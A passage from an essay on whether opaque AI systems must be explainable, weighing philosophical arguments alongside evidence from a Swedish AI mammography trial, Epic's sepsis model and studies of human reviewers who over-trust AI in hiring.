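| Where does it fail? | Misreads scanned documents, which now go to a recruiter | Haddad | Unusual layouts and applications in a second language are suspected problems, not yet tested | Anyone finds a new type of failure |

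Unanswered questions need as much attention as the answers. The hiring vendor in this example has not tested how its tool treats disabled applicants, so it should not tell an employer that the tool treats them fairly. It should also set a deadline for answering every open question that could affect a decision, or the same questions may still be open a year later.

The vendor should also run a check before an owner leaves. Her successor can use the page and the evidence behind it to predict the tool's decisions on a few dozen new applications and paired changes. If the predictions are poor, the page probably leaves out something she knows, and the vendor can still ask her what it is.

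## Deciding whether to use a system its creators do not understand

Suppose the hiring vendor's engineers fail their test. They predict the tool's decisions little better than a simple rule does, and they can't explain how it treats long career breaks. The vendor can withhold the tool, limit its use, replace it with a readable model, or keep using it if there is good evidence about its results.

Withholding a system leaves the old procedure and its errors in place. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. A model that people can read is the obvious replacement for a system its creators do not understand if the data are a table of meaningful variables, but it is hardly an option for written applications.

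Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives examples of narrower uses. One system helps doctors who suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by suggesting possible diagnoses and further tests. It doesn't estimate whether the patient has sepsis, and the doctors decide from test results they understand. In another example, a health insurer's software automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. Employees assess the rest without its help, so a person can give reasons for every rejection.

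Narrowing how a system is used reduces the problem but may not remove it. Suppose the insurer's software automatically pays 70% of valid claims from one group and 50% from another, and employees review the rest, wrongly rejecting a tenth of the valid ones. They will reject 3% of the first group's valid claims and 5% of the second's, even though a person makes every rejection. The scheme also suits insurance better than hiring, because paying one claim doesn't prevent the insurer from paying another, while an employer that fills six of its ten interview places automatically has only four left for everyone else.

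On the strong reading, the Montréal Declaration rules out relying on results alone. It also requires systems to pass strict reliability tests before they go on the market, so its drafters apparently wanted both understanding and evidence of reliability. Several philosophers think evidence of reliability can be enough.

### The case for relying on results

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque AI with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, a general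 preference for simpler but less accurate models harms patients. He also wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and developers to try it against standard care before hospitals adopt it, because he doesn't think a high score in the laboratory is enough.

The comparison with drugs is good but incomplete, because aspirin stays the same after a trial, whereas a supplier can update a language model at any time.

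Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors are justified in believing an AI system's results if a reliable process produced them. Buijsman explains that by "reliable" they mean more than accurate on a test. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs could score well on its test data and still fail their standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. To apply this standard, someone has to know at least what kind of information the system uses.

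Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges the widespread view that machine learning has a "black box problem". She thinks there are other ways to do three things that interpretability is supposed to do: justify belief in an output, prevent discrimination, and help people combine their own judgement with the system's. For example, comparing results between groups is enough to find discrimination. Amsterdam's experience supports this, since the developers could read every curve in their model but discovered its bias against women only from the results of the pilot. But someone has to choose which groups to compare, and a lender that compares only men with women will not notice that its model prefers applicants who write formally.

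Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks the software can't do any harm, because the operator would also have missed any case it misses. This is too optimistic, since an operator who gets used to the alerts may listen less carefully. But the software's accuracy clearly matters more to the caller than an explanation of its alerts.

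Robbins, by contrast, argues that lenders should not use opaque machine learning to decide on loan applications, because a refusal requires an explanation. He even doubts that explainable machine learning would be useful here. He argues that people must know which considerations are acceptable to judge an explanation, and that if they know this, they could write the rules themselves. But a lender can know that income and late payments are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. It can learn the weights from past loans and then inspect them.

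In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) point out that human decisions are often opaque too. First impressions influence loan officers, and a judge may decide which outcome is fair before looking for a precedent. Zerilli and colleagues think software should have to provide the kind of reasons we expect from people, rather than an account of its inner workings. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers.

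In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish the reasons that led someone to make a decision from the reasons that count in its favour. In the United States, an appeal court reviews the reasons in a judge's opinion without trying to find out what actually led her to the decision. Similarly, a program that allocates donor organs needs an ethically defensible pattern of allocation. They argue that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and justifiable in this sense.

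However, courts sometimes look beyond the stated reasons for a decision. A judge's bias can be grounds for overturning a ruling, and when a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the dispute is often about the employer's real reason. A good argument for rejecting her doesn't help the employer much if the real reason was her religion.

### The case for the requirement

In 2021, Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher who helped to write the Declaration, defended a strict legal requirement that organisations show they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. He bases this on public reason, an idea the philosopher John Rawls developed. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) quotes a definition under which laws and political institutions must be justifiable to everyone from "some common point of view", despite their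 disagreements. A claimant has to live with a welfare office's refusal whether or not she agrees with it. On this view, the office owes her a reason she could accept as relevant, and the fact that a network is usually right is not such a reason.

Maclure also rejects the comparison between neural networks and human minds, because it treats people as if they reasoned alone. A judge, for example, hears both sides, writes down her reasons and knows that a higher court may read them. A caseworker has rules, colleagues and a supervisor. These arrangements expose bad reasoning even though nobody can look inside their heads. Maclure adds that institutions can often deal with opacity in a more trustworthy way than new algorithms can. A welfare office might therefore satisfy him by having a person reconsider disputed cases and give reasons, even if the software's creators still didn't understand it,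 though the Declaration asks for more.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, also objects to the comparison. He argues that AI is worrying because it is opaque in a different way from people, not because it is more opaque. Applicants and employers have a lifetime of experience with human prejudice, favouritism and fatigue, so they know roughly what to look for. That experience wouldn't help them guess that a model treats a hospital's tag on an X-ray as a sign of a child's age.

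Good average results also don't show that a decision about a particular person was made for a relevant reason. Babic and colleagues imagine an otherwise fair program for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Because the number of organs is fixed, any organ she misses goes to someone else, so the number of transplants stays the same and survival rates probably wouldn't change noticeably. She would still have every right to complain. Even a correct decision can be made for a bad reason. In Robbins's example, an algorithm labels a man dangerous because of his race, and he happens to be dangerous.

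Those who rely on results can answer that developers should also run paired-change tests for irrelevant factors, such as the type of car. This is a good answer, but those who give it concede part of the point, because developers who run enough of these tests are learning which rule the system follows, and that is much of what the Declaration calls for.

The objection about individuals is more serious for some decisions than for others. Most patients care more about getting the right diagnosis than about how a program reached it, and further tests can often confirm the diagnosis. Someone who applies for a benefit or a job also has a claim to be judged on relevant grounds. Medical researchers remain divided over whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of 34 publications, found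 neither a consensus nor a trend. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 review, describes a middle position. On this view, the need for explanations increases with the stakes and the degree of automation, but large benefits can outweigh that need if there is no other way to get them, for example where there are few doctors.

### Breast cancer and sepsis

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence for a system whose reasoning nobody can fully explain. It randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the images with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) published the full results in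 *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row divides the cancers found at screening by all the cancers found, so for the AI group it is 338 / (338 + 82). The AI group had no more false alarms than the group screened without AI. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to an ecancer report from January 2026.

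The higher share may partly reflect tumours that would never have caused harm, which screening can also find. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings, a 12% lower rate that could be due to chance. The trial shows that radiologists with AI found more cancers with less work, but not that fewer women will die. It also tested one AI system in one country, so it is weaker evidence for a hospital with different equipment or patients.

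None of these conclusions depends on knowing how the network recognises a tumour. A woman with a suspicious mammogram gets further tests, and her diagnosis comes from those tests rather than the risk score. Many of the cancers that screening misses are found within a couple of years.

The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of software for patient records, is a warning about weaker evidence. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With an alarm threshold in the range Epic recommended, the results were:

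| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap between their figures. But a hospital that had relied on Epic's figures would have expected the model to perform far better than it did.

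Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, the same simple type of model as the loan formula, but Epic kept the details secret. Hospitals therefore had neither an account of the model nor independent evidence that it worked. Its input variables included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give when they already suspect an infection, so someone who knew the variables might have foreseen a problem. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model did roughly as well as guessing when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection in the blood.

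The two cases show how much depends on who tests a system and how. The Swedish researchers compared patients' results in routine screening, whereas Epic produced its own figures, which measured how well the model ranked patients, not whether it helped them. The cases don't show that opaque systems are better than readable ones.

### Where evidence about results is weak

Evidence about results is most convincing when chance decides who gets the new system, errors come to light quickly, the setting stays the same and people can appeal. It is least convincing when nobody learns what would have happened to the people turned away, when there is disagreement about the goal, or when the people assessed change over time. Decisions about credit, welfare and jobs do worse than breast screening on most of these points:

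| | Breast screening | Credit | Welfare investigations | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random comparison | Done on a large scale | Possible with small loans | Possible but intrusive | Possible but slow |
| People wrongly turned away or wrongly passed over | Many discovered within a few years | Rarely discovered | Rarely discovered | Rarely discovered |
| Agreement on the goal | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
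| Stability | Fairly high | Low in a recession | Low when the rules change | Low, since jobs differ |
| Appeal | Further tests or a second opinion | Often limited to wrong data | Usually possible | Rare |

A lender can approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, to find out how many would repay. Suppose it would refuse 3,000 applicants a year and offers small loans to 300 of them. If 210 repay, about 70% of the whole group, or 2,100 people a year, would probably repay a loan of that size, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The experiment leaves 90 people with a debt they couldn't pay, so the loans must be small. It also doesn't provide the reasons that the law requires lenders to give each refused applicant.

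A welfare agency that investigates a claimant usually finds out whether its suspicion was justified. To learn about the people its model didn't flag, it would also have to investigate some of them at random, which means demanding bank statements from people nobody suspects. A trial could measure how many needless investigations each group faces under each procedure, but it couldn't determine which distribution is fair. Amsterdam had to decide that politically. A trial's results can also become outdated when a new law changes who is entitled to a benefit.

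Hiring is the hardest of the three. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job, and it judges the people it hires partly by managers' ratings, which can contain the same prejudices as the tool. The employer could interview a few low-rated applicants at random, but this would not reveal small biases. If 15% of one group and 12% of another deserved an offer, an employer would need about 2,000 interviews per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A vendor could combine the results of many employers, but those employers want different things from their staff.

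Appeals can reveal errors that statistics miss, but they work best when someone understands the decision. As Buijsman points out, an applicant can correct false data if she knows which data the lender used. If the data are right but she disagrees with the reasoning, she needs to know what the reasoning was. A company that wants to rely on appeals instead of understanding its system therefore needs another way to give people reasons, such as having an employee decide the case again from the beginning.

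For these reasons, a vendor that doesn't understand its hiring tool has little basis for letting it reject people, even if employers are satisfied with the people they hire. The same is true of a welfare agency that can't explain whom its model selects. A lender can collect better evidence, but it can usually avoid the problem by using a readable model.

### Adding a human decision-maker

Many companies respond to doubts about a system by having an employee make the final decision. The Declaration also says that, where time and circumstances permit, a human being should make the final decision about a person's life, quality of life or reputation, and that this decision should be "free and informed". But an employee who sees an applicant's rating without knowing what produced it is poorly informed, and having her make the decision doesn't help anyone understand how the system works.

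People often make poor use of a system's advice, according to experiments that Buijsman summarises. In one of them, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% after seeing its answers. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, so they benefited little from its accuracy.

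In a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they trusted the better system too much to check it carefully. A vendor that improves its tool may therefore make human review of it less effective.

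Showing people an explanation doesn't reliably solve this. In several studies, attribution scores and counterfactual explanations made little or no difference to how well people used a system or predicted its outputs. Buijsman thinks these explanations failed because they didn't give people real understanding. A few studies had better results with explanations designed to make the answers in a specific task easier to check.

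Letting people form their own judgement first probably helps more. In another Swedish screening study, a radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, and either could flag it for follow-up. A hiring vendor could copy this by having a recruiter read every application without seeing the tool's rating, and forwarding anyone whom the recruiter favours or the tool rates highly. The tool could then never reject an applicant by itself. However, the recruiter would have to read every application, so the tool would not save the employer any time, and saving time is usually the reason for buying one.

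If recruiters do see the ratings, the vendor should measure whether they catch mistakes. It could take 80 applications on which several experienced recruiters agree, change the ratings of 40 to clearly wrong ones, and give all 80 to recruiters who don't know which ratings are false. A recruiter who corrects 10 of the 40 false ratings would miss three quarters of such errors in practice. The other 40 show how often she overrules a correct rating. The vendor should run this test on real candidates' past applications and repeat it after a few months, when the recruiters have had time to come to trust the tool.
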